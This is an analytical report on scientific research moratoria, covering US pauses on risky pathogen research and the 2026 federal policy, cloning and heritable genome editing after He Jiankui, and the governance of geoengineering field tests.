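The government missed the deadlines in the order, and NIH appears to have missed the next one as well.

| What officials had to produce | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A replacement for the 2024 policy | 2 September 2025 | Released on 28 July 2026, nearly 11 months late |
| New rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA | August 2025 | Issued on 5 November 2026, 15 months late |
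| A strategy for research without federal funding | 1 November 2025 | In July 2026 officials were still leaving the question to a working group |
| Guidance from funding agencies on the July 2026 policy | 17 November 2026 | NIH had apparently issued none by late November |

A former NIH contractor told Reason (2025) that he saw no practical reason for missing the first of these.

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for work on any biological agent if the work could have serious consequences for society and has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes. These include making the agent spread more easily, making a vaccine less effective against it, and bringing back an extinct germ. Creating mirror organisms also counts. If a project might lead to one of these outcomes, a single independent body must review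 it and advise the funding agency. The agencies had until 18 October 2026 to set up this body.

The new policy replaced those of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024, but the 2025 suspension stays in force until the agencies issue their guidance and the review body is set up. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of policy changes, still described the research as paused and told institutions to watch for guidance. As 2026 ends, the new review procedures are not yet working, and a scientist with a suspended project has no clear way to restart it. Older regulations on handling especially dangerous germs still apply, as do the recombinant DNA guidelines, which NIH proposed in August to replace with broader biosafety rules.

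| | 2012 pledge | 2014 funding pause | 2025 suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Imposed by** | 39 researchers | White House | President |
| **Work covered** | Experiments on how H5N1 spreads | Gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS | "Dangerous" gain-of-function work on any germ or toxin |
| **Expected length** | 60 days | About a year | 120 days |
| **Actual length** | A year | Three years and two months | 19 months so far |
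| **Projects stopped** | No public count | 21, of which NIH exempted 10 | 40 |
| **Rules that followed** | 2013 funding framework for H5N1 | 2017 review framework | July 2026 policy |

### More authority, less agreement

The authority behind these pauses has grown. The 39 researchers had only persuasion to hold one another to their pause. In 2014, officials could withhold funding, and under the 2026 policy, agencies can bar a scientist or institution from federal life sciences funding for up to five years. But the federal policies all rest on executive power, so a president can discard them, as Trump did with the 2024 policy before anyone had used it. A review body has little chance to build up experience if a new administration may abolish it.

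Detection has also improved, at least in the formal rules. Under the 2017 framework, outsiders had to trust agencies to spot risky proposals. Now scientists must state in writing whether a project meets the definition, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. A scientist who unexpectedly gets a dangerous result must stop work and report it within 24 hours. Detection still depends heavily on the honesty and judgement of scientists, who can lose funding for failing to recognise a dangerous result.

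It has become harder to tell in advance which research a pause covers. The 2012 pledge covered one virus, and the 2014 pause covered three. The 2017 framework applied to any germ that might cause a pandemic, and the 2026 policy applies to anything that can cause disease. The decision in each case now depends on what experts would expect to happen with "non-trivial likelihood". Lipsitch, who wants strict controls, told reporters that the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive" (SEJ, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Two careful laboratories could read the definition differently, and each could mistake the other's good-faith reading for a breach.

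All three pauses also lasted longer than expected, and two of them ran over by months or years without a firm new end date. A virologist asked to stop for 120 days next time would be sensible to plan for two or three years. These overruns probably harm the capacity for restraint more than any single rule does, because they give even a cooperative scientist a reason to refuse.

### How far the pauses reached

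In 2014 officials could only ask privately funded scientists to stop, and the 2017 framework did not bind those scientists either. The gap became obvious in 2022, when Boston University drew criticism for an experiment with an altered coronavirus. University officials said the study fell outside the rules because it had no federal funding (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*). Karmella Haynes, a member of the biosecurity board, agreed that rules for everyone would be ideal but said that enforcing them was "beyond our charge" (quoted in Genetic Literacy Project, *COVID research transparency*, 2022).

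The 2026 policy goes further by requiring any institution that takes federal life sciences money to check all its research in the field, whoever pays for it, and report risky work to its main federal funder every year. The government should therefore learn of any repeat of the Boston experiment. But a company that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to do the same, and warned that refusing may count against it if it ever applies for federal funding. The CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, notes that the policy is not a legal ban on privately funded work, which only Congress could impose.

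The new rules on synthetic DNA have the same gap. Harvard Medical School says that from July 2027, scientists with NIH funding must buy synthetic DNA only from approved suppliers, which have to screen orders for dangerous sequences. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and that responsible firms have had to compete against those that skip it. Major American suppliers have endorsed a law covering the whole market, and both chambers of Congress have bills for one. This looks like an assurance problem, because many firms would accept the cost if they knew their competitors had to pay it too.

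The voluntary pledge of 2012 probably had the widest reach abroad, since its signatories came from several countries and included both teams that had started the controversy. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export permit before publishing, and a Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013. No other government is known to have matched the American funding pause of 2014, which affected foreign laboratories only if they had American grants.

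The 2026 policy encourages other countries to stop dangerous gain-of-function research, whoever funds it. It also bars federal funding for any life sciences research in countries of concern, including China. This may keep American money out of dangerous projects, but it also gives up American officials' main influence over laboratories there, much as refusing to fund in vitro fertilisation gave up influence over that research at home. The influence abroad had proved weak, however, as the Wuhan institute never gave NIH the laboratory records it requested.

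### What each pause took from the last

Oversight of this research had some continuity until 2024. The 2013 framework for H5N1 introduced review by the health department, and the 2017 framework extended that review to other potential pandemic pathogens. The biosecurity board advised on the bird flu papers in 2011, on the funding pause in 2016 and on the reforms that led to the 2024 policy. A few critics and defenders of the research, including Lipsitch, took part throughout. This is modest evidence of lasting capacity, although the board that the pauses gave work to had existed before the first one.

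In 2025 officials mostly started over. The 2024 policy had been through years of consultation, and universities had trained staff to apply it. The administration could have let it take effect and tightened it later, but it discarded the policy, suspended projects and took 14 months to issue a replacement. The 2026 policy keeps some parts of the earlier system, including committees at each institution and the threat of losing grants. But the U.S. Government describes it as a shift away from the earlier lists of pathogens, so much of what institutions learned about applying those lists is now out of date.

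### Who bore the costs

Many virologists argue that vague pauses stopped useful work and taught their colleagues to distrust the next one. NIH's decision to exempt nearly half the projects it had stopped in 2014 supports the first claim, as does the 2025 list of suspended projects. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that about half of the 40 suspended projects concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and that officials also stopped some antibody research with no direct connection to a pathogen. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall told reporters that the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) says that it supports robust oversight but that shutting down such broad categories will make it harder to respond to outbreaks.

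The pause directly affected only a small part of biology, since NIH funds tens of thousands of projects, but it badly set back the people involved, because a three-year pause can outlast a young scientist's contract. It could have done more harm by discouraging scientists who were unsure of the rules from proposing experiments, but nobody has measured how many they avoided proposing.

Nobody has measured the distrust either. Virologists had reasons to resist outside control before any of these pauses, so their complaints alone do not show that the pauses caused the distrust. But Lipsitch, who has campaigned for restrictions for more than a decade, also finds the latest rules too vague, which suggests that this objection is not just resistance to control. People on both sides would probably have accepted a short list of forbidden experiments more readily than a definition that covers tuberculosis.

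The critics' account of 2012 and the virologists' account of later years can both be true. In 2012 the researchers had a chance to propose a narrow limit and have outsiders test it, but they mostly defended their work. That made it easier for officials to impose something broader in 2014. The later pauses were so broad that they gave virologists grounds to treat any proposed restriction as an attack on their field. If so, each side's handling of one pause made the other less willing to cooperate in the next.

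### COVID-19

Nobody has established how the COVID-19 pandemic began. Some people suspect the virus came from a laboratory in Wuhan, while others think the evidence points to wild or farmed animals. The American-funded experiments in Wuhan involved bat viruses only distantly related to the one that caused the pandemic, but they still turned an obscure argument about grant review into a national political dispute.

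Some tightening would probably have happened anyway. Lipsitch and others had been asking for it since the bird flu experiments, and NIH asked the biosecurity board to re-examine the 2017 framework in January 2020, before the outbreak became a pandemic. Reason also notes that fear of a laboratory accident was once a mainstream concern, and that three successive administrations, from both parties, had acted on it.

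COVID-19 explains the form of the later rules better than the earlier pauses do. It led the board to include germs with low death rates. It also focused attention on foreign laboratories, a minor theme in 2014 but a large part of the 2026 policy. The change from reviewing the riskiest experiments to prohibiting them seems very unlikely without a pandemic that many voters blamed on such research. Without COVID-19, the most likely result would have been something like the 2024 policy, arriving a little later and staying in force.

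The pandemic also discredited the institutions that the earlier pauses had left. NIH had examined the Wuhan project during the 2014 pause and let it continue, so people who suspected a laboratory leak distrusted the existing reviewers. An administration that shared this view had little reason to build on their work. The suspicion of a leak has done more to change the rules than either earlier pause, though it may be mistaken and the virus may have come from animals. If the virus did come from a laboratory, the American pauses failed to reach the place where restraint mattered most.

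## Case history: human cloning and heritable genome editing

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in China, announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited when they were embryos. His experiment broke an informal international pause on making gene-edited babies. Three years earlier, the organisers of an international summit had called such experiments irresponsible, and several American scientists knew what He was planning. The case is therefore an unusually direct test of whether an understanding among scientists can restrain someone determined to go ahead.

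Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo and using it to start a pregnancy, so that the child can pass the change on to descendants. Ordinary gene therapy alters somatic cells, the other cells of the body, so its effects end with the patient. The usual editing tool is CRISPR, which cuts DNA at a chosen point and relies on the cell to repair the cut in the desired way.

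### Safety and morality

CRISPR sometimes cuts DNA in the wrong place, and the repair can go wrong even when the cut is right. Later generations could inherit these mistakes. CRISPR may also edit only some of an embryo's cells, which biologists call mosaicism. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) explains that a clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing before a pregnancy, so it cannot tell whether the rest are sound.

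Other objections would remain even if the technique were perfect. *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing* (Lander, Baylis and colleagues, 2019) mentions pressure on parents to enhance their children, stigma for people with disabilities, and wider inequality if only some families can pay. Many religious groups think people should not redesign human biology at all.

Pauses in this field are partly risk-management moratoria and partly principled-conflict moratoria. Researchers can answer the safety objections with better tools, but no experiment will settle whether parents should choose their children's genes. People with either kind of objection can support the same pause but have different expectations about how, or whether, it will end.

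### The cloning moratoria

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. They had replaced the nucleus of an egg with the nucleus of a body cell. Ten days later President Clinton barred federal funding for cloning human beings and asked privately funded researchers to hold off while a bioethics commission studied the matter for 90 days. The main biotechnology trade association agreed immediately, and several scientific societies later adopted voluntary five-year moratoria.

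The commission struggled to agree on the ethics, so it rested its case against cloning a child largely on the danger to the child. It recommended a law imposing a three-to-five-year moratorium. Clinton sent Congress a bill for a five-year moratorium, which failed. In early 1998 a scientist said he would clone humans before Congress could stop him, and the FDA responded that any attempt without its approval would be illegal. Some senators wanted a much broader law that would have made it a crime to create cloned embryos even for research. Drug companies and medical organisations campaigned against this bill, arguing that the FDA and the voluntary moratoria gave enough protection. Opponents blocked the bill with a filibuster.

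A voluntary pause had taken the place of law, which is one way a pause can reduce later capacity for coordinated restraint. Herzog and Parson conclude that the voluntary moratoria helped calm the public and forestall restrictive regulation. The broader bill would have stopped valuable research, so its loss is hard to regret, but Congress never passed a narrow one either.

Nearly every government opposed cloning a child, and in 2001 France and Germany proposed a United Nations treaty against it. The United States and others also wanted to outlaw cloning embryos for research, and the two sides never reached a compromise. In 2005 the General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration instead.

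The FDA's claim of authority, which nobody had challenged by 2016, survived as law, as did prohibitions in several American states and many countries, and a 1998 European protocol. Some of these laws defined cloning so narrowly that they didn't cover newer techniques. The voluntary moratoria left no organisation to monitor compliance and no means of deciding what should happen after five years.

No one has credibly reported a cloned baby, but the moratoria may be only a small part of the reason. After Dolly, scientists needed another two decades to clone a monkey by the same method, and few people have ever wanted a clone.

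### What genome editing inherited

Cloning gave opponents of heritable editing some law to build on. In the United States, the main barrier to editing works through the FDA, so it depends on the kind of authority over embryos that the agency asserted in 1998. European governments already had a stronger instrument in the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention, which prohibits any intervention intended to change the genes of a person's descendants. About 30 countries have ratified it, though Britain and Germany have not. The Council opened the convention for signature within weeks of the Dolly announcement, but its drafters had finished the text before Dolly became news, so the cloning moratoria cannot have caused it.

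Scientists inherited less from the cloning years. The NIH committee that reviewed gene therapy had long refused to consider heritable changes, but it had power only over those who needed its approval, and nothing from the cloning years would have helped anyone notice a secret experiment. Lander and colleagues cited the failed cloning treaty as a reason not to attempt one for editing.

### The line drawn in 2015

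In early 2015 a group that included Paul Berg and David Baltimore, two organisers of the 1975 Asilomar meeting, urged scientists not to make gene-edited babies yet. That December, American, British and Chinese academies held a summit in Washington. Its organising committee wrote that it would be "irresponsible to proceed with any clinical use" until scientists had resolved the safety issues and there was "broad societal consensus" about the particular application.

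The committee set two conditions for ending its pause, one for each kind of objection, but named nobody to decide when either had been met. Other expert groups soon seemed to relax these conditions. *Heritable Genome Editing in a Global Context* (2019) recounts that in 2017 the US National Academies recommended allowing trials to prevent severe single-gene diseases under strict oversight. In July 2018 Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics concluded that heritable editing could be acceptable in some circumstances. Both bodies wanted extensive public participation first, but Lander and colleagues report that some commentators took such statements to mean that broad consensus was no longer essential.

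In the same month as the summit, Congress adopted a clearer restriction, a spending-bill rider that stops the FDA from considering any proposal to start a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo. Since companies need the FDA's permission to test new treatments on people, the rider makes such a pregnancy effectively illegal. Congress has to renew it every year. A House subcommittee dropped it in 2019, but lawmakers restored it within weeks. The rider does not stop privately funded scientists from editing embryos in the laboratory, according to a report republished by Jewish World Review.

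### Who knew about He's experiment

He Jiankui edited a gene called *CCR5*, hoping to protect the children from HIV. The medical case was poor. Lander and colleagues note that disabling the gene may make influenza and West Nile virus more dangerous, and that the experiment could not help anybody who already had HIV. He's team told the public little, but he confided in several scientists abroad. Matthew Porteus, a gene-editing specialist at Stanford, heard about the plan in early 2018 and told him it was wrong. The Nobel laureate Craig Mello, who advised one of He's companies, learned of the pregnancy by email that April. Mello replied that He was risking the child's health, and asked not to be kept informed.

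As far as is known, neither of them alerted a regulator. Stanford investigated Porteus and two colleagues who had also been in contact with He, and cleared them in 2019, finding that they had raised serious concerns with him directly. They had understandable reasons for going no further. He Jiankui claimed to have ethical approval, which Chinese investigators later said was forged. Scientists routinely keep one another's unpublished work confidential, and an American worried about a Chinese hospital had no obvious authority to contact. Anyone who had argued with He could also hope to have changed his mind.

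The public found out in November, when a journalist at *MIT Technology Review* discovered the trial in a Chinese registry. He Jiankui had registered it only that month, long after the pregnancy began. In repeated-game terms, several people could see the breach at least seven months before anyone responded. Better monitoring would have helped little if scientists had no way to act on what it showed. Lander and colleagues similarly note that nobody created a mechanism for international dialogue about clinical use in the three years after the first summit.

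The vague wording of 2015 probably mattered less. He hid the work from regulators, which people rarely do when they believe they have permission.

### Punishment and detection after 2018

The announcement came just before the second summit, in Hong Kong. *Heritable human genome editing* quotes the organisers as saying that the experiment "was irresponsible and failed to conform with international norms". But *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* reports that they also thought it was time to define a path towards clinical trials. Scientists who wanted a firm limit could fairly complain that the first serious breach had brought permitted trials closer.

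In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen, China, convicted He Jiankui of illegal medical practice and sentenced him to three years in prison. Health ministry rules had already forbidden the experiment, but the criminal law did not mention it. An amendment that took effect in 2021 made implanting a gene-edited or cloned embryo a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison. A new civil code also required research on human genes and embryos to comply with the law and ethics, and guidelines issued in 2024 ruled out clinical research on heritable editing.

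Many other countries already had prohibitions, about 30 of them in legislation, according to Lander and colleagues. In 2020 Françoise Baylis, one of that article's lead authors, and three colleagues published a survey of 106 countries and found that 75 prohibited heritable editing, five of them with some exceptions. None of the 106 expressly permitted it. The survey's total is higher partly because it also counts guidelines and treaties, and guidelines are often easier to evade than legislation.

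The World Health Organization (WHO) formed an expert committee within weeks of He's announcement. It opened a registry of genome-editing trials in 2019 and published a governance framework in 2021, whose recommendations included a confidential way to report suspicious research. This recommendation addressed what had gone wrong in 2018, but it has had little visible result. The registry relies on researchers choosing to register their trials, so it would probably not have listed He's until the month it became public.

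Enforcement therefore became much stronger in China, while detection improved much less. The next scientist to receive a confidential email like Mello's would at least know that staying silent looks bad in hindsight. They may well report it sooner as a result, but detection would still depend on the conscience of whoever happens to receive the email.

### The dispute over a global moratorium

In March 2019 Lander, Baylis and 16 others from seven countries called on governments to pledge not to allow any clinical use of heritable genome editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, any country could approve a particular use if it gave perhaps two years' notice, consulted internationally, evaluated the case openly and found broad consensus among its citizens. A coordinating body, possibly under WHO, would support the system. Laboratory research could continue throughout.

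This proposal was much better designed than the 2015 statement because it had an end date, a procedure for resuming and a body to run it. It let each country reach its own conclusion, which avoided the disagreement that had blocked the cloning treaty. The pledge would have been voluntary, but the notice period would have given other governments time to object before a pregnancy began.

Berg and Baltimore had both organised Asilomar, but only Berg signed the call for a moratorium, so experience of one successful pause does not determine a scientist's view of another. Baltimore agreed that heritable editing was not yet safe or medically justified, but he had called a ban "draconian" and wanted rules that could change with the science. Jennifer Doudna, who shared the Nobel prize for CRISPR with one of the signatories, did not sign either, and wrote later that year that moratoria were no longer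 strong enough and that the field needed regulation. Helen O'Neill, a geneticist at University College London, thought the call unnecessary because so many countries already banned heritable editing, and worried that legitimate research could lose funding as a result of the call.

Almost none of these critics wanted gene-edited babies soon, though their aims differed. They disagreed about what a moratorium would add. Lander replied that something like a moratorium already existed, and that the open question was how nations would decide whether to end it. Governments never adopted the proposal, so that question remained unresolved.

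Some people came to believe that a proposed moratorium had been adopted. *Germline genome editing of human IVF embryos*, a 2024 article by a medical ethicist, describes a five-year international moratorium after He Jiankui's experiment and responds to colleagues who had assumed it was about to expire. If specialists can misremember a proposal as an agreement with a deadline, a less scrupulous entrepreneur could plausibly claim that the deadline has passed.

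At the third summit, in London in 2023, the organisers said that heritable editing had not yet been shown to be safe and effective, and that the public debate had not concluded. They moved back towards the caution of 2015 but created no body to enforce it.

### Ten more years, and the companies

In May 2025 three organisations that represent gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable genome editing. They argued in Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) that the technique is unsafe, the world lacks suitable rules, and patients have little need of it. They also proposed stronger laws, no academic or financial rewards for unsanctioned work, and limits on access to equipment and materials. Limiting access is more practical than issuing another statement because it would make an experiment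 harder to carry out, not just harder to defend.

The groups that called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable genome editing gave up little by doing so. Their members develop somatic therapies, which compete with embryo editing for money and patients and could suffer if a scandal turned the public against all gene editing. Because restraint serves their interests, their support for it is weak evidence that they would hold back from something they wanted to do. Undark reports that they expect the necessary safety research to take "much more than a decade". If they are right, a ten-year moratorium would bind only people willing to skip that research.

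By then such people seemed to be multiplying. Cathy Tie's Manhattan Genomics, at first called Manhattan Project, was the first company to publicly announce plans to work towards gene-edited babies, according to NPR (2025). Bootstrap Bio, in California, wanted to raise intelligence as well as prevent disease, and told investors it might start human trials in Honduras. Preventive, in San Francisco, raised nearly $30 million from investors including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. It says it will establish whether editing is safe before selling it, though it has reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) repeated the three organisations' call in response to these commercial plans.

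Two of the companies soon failed for reasons unrelated to any moratorium. Bootstrap Bio ran out of money in late 2025, and the founders of Manhattan Genomics fell out over where to base the business. In March 2026 Tie started another company, Origin Genomics, which says it will work only in the United States and follow federal rules. But the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* reports that Tie has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which let some patients use unapproved treatments, as a way around the federal prohibition. Stein (2026), in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, says Origin aims to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Another firm, Nucleus Genomics, already sells embryo screening for $9,999 and is paying for editing research at Columbia University.

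The technique was also improving. Researchers had begun to use base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands, and a Columbia team reported that it worked efficiently and precisely in early human embryos. The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) said in June that the newer method might make engineered embryos possible. But the same month, ISCT relayed a headline that base editing in embryos "fixes some mutations and creates others".

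Scientists and officials continued to press for restraint in 2026. In August, Smith and Hunt (2026) again argued for at least ten more years of restraint in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*. In October, two American bioethicists asked for standards backed by credible international oversight, according to *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026). The same month, South Africa held a national dialogue on whether to allow heritable editing. Its health research ethics council had published guidelines in 2024 but withdrew them in 2025 after scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patient advocates objected, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026).

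### How the arrangements do on the five tests

Some countries have strong authority to enforce restrictions, but there is almost none at the international level, where WHO can only advise. China can imprison offenders, and the FDA can refuse to consider an application, although the American rider would lapse if Congress failed to renew it even once. Patent holders can also restrict use. The Broad Institute, which licenses base editing and a related method, told Undark that its written licences forbid any use to modify the human germline. It could sue a company that broke the terms, at least where its patents apply.

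It is still hard to tell who complies. Fertility clinics are numerous and private, an edited baby looks like any other, and scientists have no well-known channel for reporting suspicions. Companies that advertise their plans are easy to watch, but not everyone does, and He Jiankui did not.

The rule that nobody should start a pregnancy with an edited embryo is unusually clear, and far easier to apply than the definitions of dangerous gain-of-function research. The conditions for ending it are as vague as they were in 2015. No one has said what would count as broad societal consensus or who would measure it. Smith and Hunt's moratorium would last at least ten years, and would not end until governments had adequate rules in place. Ben Hurlbut, a scholar who criticises the Asilomar model, told Undark that the American rider has "held a line" and bought time for discussion, but that scientists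 have become less interested in having that discussion.

The prohibitions cover most countries with large scientific communities, though probably not every place that would welcome a clinic. *Evolved Eugenics and Reinforcement of "Othering"* argues that the international safeguards bind nobody and depend on scientists' good faith, which was their weakness in 2018.

Existing capacity for restraint has been reused more successfully than the rest of the record would suggest. In June 2019 the Moscow biologist Denis Rebrikov said he hoped to implant edited embryos. WHO's director-general asked regulators in all countries not to allow such work until they had properly considered its implications, and that October Russia's health ministry endorsed WHO's position and called clinical use premature. Rebrikov is not known to have gone ahead. This is the clearest case in which the response to one breach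 helped restrain the next person who wanted to proceed, although Rebrikov had announced his plan in advance and said he would seek approval.

### Coordination, technique and demand

Very few people have tried to make gene-edited babies, so the informal moratorium could look much more effective than it is. The table lists the best-known attempts and proposals since 2018.

| Attempt or proposal | Outcome | What mainly stopped it | Role of coordination |
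|---|---|---|---|
| He, China, 2018 | Children born | Nothing in time | Failed |
| Rebrikov, Russia, 2019 | No known pregnancy | Health ministry | Substantial |
| South Africa's guidelines, 2024 | Withdrawn in 2025 | Objections from scientists and others | Some |
| Bootstrap Bio, 2025 | Closed | Lack of money | Indirect at most |
| Manhattan Genomics, 2025 | Closed | Dispute between founders | None apparent |
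| Preventive and Origin Genomics | Still doing research | Law and unproven technique | Some |

Heritable genome editing has little medical demand because most couples who carry a genetic disease can screen their embryos and implant a healthy one. Editing would help only couples whose embryos would all have the disease. One analysis of 19 disorders estimated that such couples account for fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States, though sickle cell disease may put thousands of couples in this position in sub-Saharan Africa. With so few patients, most doctors and companies give up almost nothing by waiting, so the pause requires little restraint from them.

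Demand for enhancement could be much larger. The biologist Max Berry told a 2025 meeting in Berkeley that there was "not really any benefit" in editing for disease, and that most people in the room wanted smarter babies. But many genes with small effects influence intelligence, and nobody knows how to edit them all safely. Immature technique has therefore held back the people who are most tempted. If the technique improves, the temptation *T* will rise for the group that cares least about the scientific societies' opinion.

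In mitochondrial replacement, a related technique, doctors move the nucleus of a woman's egg or embryo into a donor's so that the child avoids diseases caused by faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. Girls born this way can pass the donor's mitochondrial DNA to their own children. Britain legalised the procedure in 2015, and in 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported eight births. The American rider blocks it, and a New York team carried out the embryo transfer in Mexico, which led to a birth in 2016. The rider has therefore stopped some procedures that doctors could otherwise perform, but moved others abroad. Britain's decision also shows that governments did not regard all heritable changes as equally forbidden.

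Informal pressure probably restrains scientists and investors too. The Center for Genetics and Society has republished a columnist's report that some scientists privately favour a more liberal approach to embryo editing but are too timid to say so, doubtless with He's fate in mind. According to a Financial Times report retold by the Chinese news site ifeng, one venture capital firm has avoided embryo editing because of the ethical issues, and a founder of Manhattan Genomics said that uncertain regulation may put off investors. The failure of Bootstrap Bio is therefore slightly better evidence for the norm than it first appears, because a startup in a respectable field might have raised the money.

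The response to He Jiankui's 2018 announcement also suggests that most scientists had no wish to go ahead with heritable editing in the first place. If only the threat of retaliation had been restraining them, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, his breach should have set off a race. Instead, almost everybody condemned him, and only Rebrikov is known to have made serious plans to follow soon afterwards. Restraint of this kind can survive a breach, but we can infer little from it about how scientists would behave if editing were safe and profitable and their competitors had already started.

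## Case history: geoengineering field tests

No organisation backed the informal pause that He Jiankui broke. Governments have tried to restrain geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate to offset global warming) both with an organisation and without one. They dealt with ocean experiments through treaties on dumping waste at sea, which already had scientific advisers and a permit system, but with atmospheric experiments mostly through general declarations. Both efforts began between 2008 and 2010 and involved many of the same governments and campaigners, so the comparison is closer than most.

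### Small tests and large fears

Ocean fertilisation adds iron or another nutrient to seawater to make plankton bloom. The plankton take up carbon dioxide as they grow, and some of the carbon sinks when they die. *Marine geoengineering*, a guide from the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, warns that the method may disrupt food webs and cause harmful algal blooms.

Stratospheric aerosol injection would spread reflective particles high in the atmosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do. Mount Pinatubo released about 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide in 1991 and cooled the Earth by roughly half a degree Celsius for about a year. Herzog and Parson note that such methods could work within about a year and at "shockingly low cost", but would do nothing about ocean acidification. Stopping them after decades of use would quickly bring back the warming they had masked.

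A field test uses far too little material to change the climate. SCoPEx, the best-known proposal, would have released at most about two kilograms of chalk dust. Opponents mostly accept this but fear what the test would lead to. SRM360's *Outdoor SRM Experiments* lists their concerns that the technology will weaken efforts to cut emissions, that one country will use it without consulting others, and that people should not interfere with nature this way. Some governance experts similarly said that opponents object to the "symbolic act of going outside".

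If each test makes a slightly larger one look reasonable, no single test will seem worth stopping, so opponents have a point that preventing the last test means objecting to the first. No environmental assessment, however favourable, can answer that objection, so pauses on these tests are partly principled-conflict moratoria, even when their supporters present them as risk management.

### Iron in the ocean

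Between 1993 and 2009 oceanographers ran about a dozen iron fertilisation experiments, mostly to learn what limits plankton growth. Governments became concerned when companies proposed to fertilise much larger areas and sell carbon credits. In May 2008 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity asked governments to prevent ocean fertilisation until it had an adequate scientific basis, except for small studies in coastal waters. Oceanographers protested that the exception was useless, because most of the iron-poor water they wanted to study is far from any coast.

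That October the members of the London Convention and the London Protocol, the two global treaties on dumping at sea, resolved instead that nobody should fertilise the ocean except for "legitimate scientific research", wherever it took place. In 2010 they adopted a framework for deciding which projects qualified. Neither decision is binding, but the members knew how to work together, having already suspended and then banned the dumping of radioactive waste under the same treaties.

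In January 2009 German and Indian scientists sailed from Cape Town to fertilise part of the South Atlantic in an experiment called LOHAFEX. Germany's environment ministry objected that the experiment would break the biodiversity decision governments had adopted in Bonn. The research ministry told the scientists to wait while outside reviewers assessed the plan, and let them start about two weeks later, after favourable reviews. They fertilised about 300 square kilometres and found that small animals ate most of the extra plankton, so little carbon sank. Officials had suspended a defined activity, assigned reviewers to assess it and let it proceed based on the result, which has happened this promptly in few of the larger pauses.

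In July 2012 a company owned by an Indigenous village in Haida Gwaii, a group of islands off Canada's Pacific coast, spread about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate in the open ocean. It hoped to revive the local salmon and sell carbon credits. Canada belonged to both dumping treaties, yet the public learned of the release only in October, when *The Guardian* reported it. Canadian investigators later searched the company's offices but are not known to have charged anyone.

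The treaty members expressed "grave concern" and began making their rules binding. In 2013, the members of the London Protocol adopted an amendment that would require governments to forbid any listed technique unless the project was research and had a permit. So far the list contains only ocean fertilisation, though members can add to it. Columbia Law School's *International Governance of mCDR* (2025), an analysis of the law on removing carbon dioxide with the ocean, describes the amendment as an attempt to codify the limits the members had set in 2008.

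The amendment takes effect only when two thirds of the protocol's members, about 37 of roughly 55, have accepted it. Marine Link's *UK First to Accept Marine Geoengineering Amendments* (2016) reports that Britain was the first to do so, nearly three years after the vote. The IMO counted nine acceptances in 2025, eight from European states and one from Australia. At that average rate, the amendment would take effect in the 2060s. IMO's *Statement on Marine Geoengineering* says that members drew up a plan in 2025 to speed up acceptance, and IEAGHG's *London Convention and London Protocol Annual Meeting LC47/LP20 meeting 2025* records another reminder to governments that had not acted. The nonbinding resolutions apply in the meantime.

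The members have nevertheless kept using the procedure. In 2023, according to the IMO, they called for deferring four newer techniques except for legitimate research. One adds alkaline material to seawater so that it absorbs more carbon dioxide. Two others would reflect sunlight by brightening clouds over the sea or whitening its surface. The ocean treaties have thus begun to cover part of solar geoengineering, the term for methods that reflect sunlight.

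### A declaration about the atmosphere

In October 2010 the members of the biodiversity convention extended their 2008 decision to all geoengineering that might affect biodiversity. They agreed that nobody should carry it out until it had an adequate scientific basis and governments had properly considered the risks, except for small studies in a controlled setting.

Campaigners call the decision a moratorium. It has a scope and end conditions, and nearly every country belongs to the convention, though the United States has never joined. Most lawyers say the decision binds nobody, because it only invites governments to consider guidance. It is best described as a recommendation to hold a moratorium, and few governments acted on it. Governments made adequate science a condition for going ahead but named nobody to judge when that condition had been met. Gruener (2026), in *A Plan to Answer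 the Sunlight Reflection Question*, complains that six decades after the first papers nobody can say whether the world could ever use aerosol injection responsibly, and that the field has had no shared plan for finding out. Her organisation published such a plan, with 45 research activities, in September 2026, 16 years after the decision.

In one of the first tests, British researchers on a project called SPICE planned to pump about 150 litres of water up a hose to a balloon one kilometre above a disused airfield. Their funder made them wait while they consulted the public, and the campaign organisation ETC Group led the opposition. The project's leaders cancelled the test in May 2012. SRM360 attributes the cancellation to the discovery that two of the people involved had a patent on related technology, rather than to the opposition.

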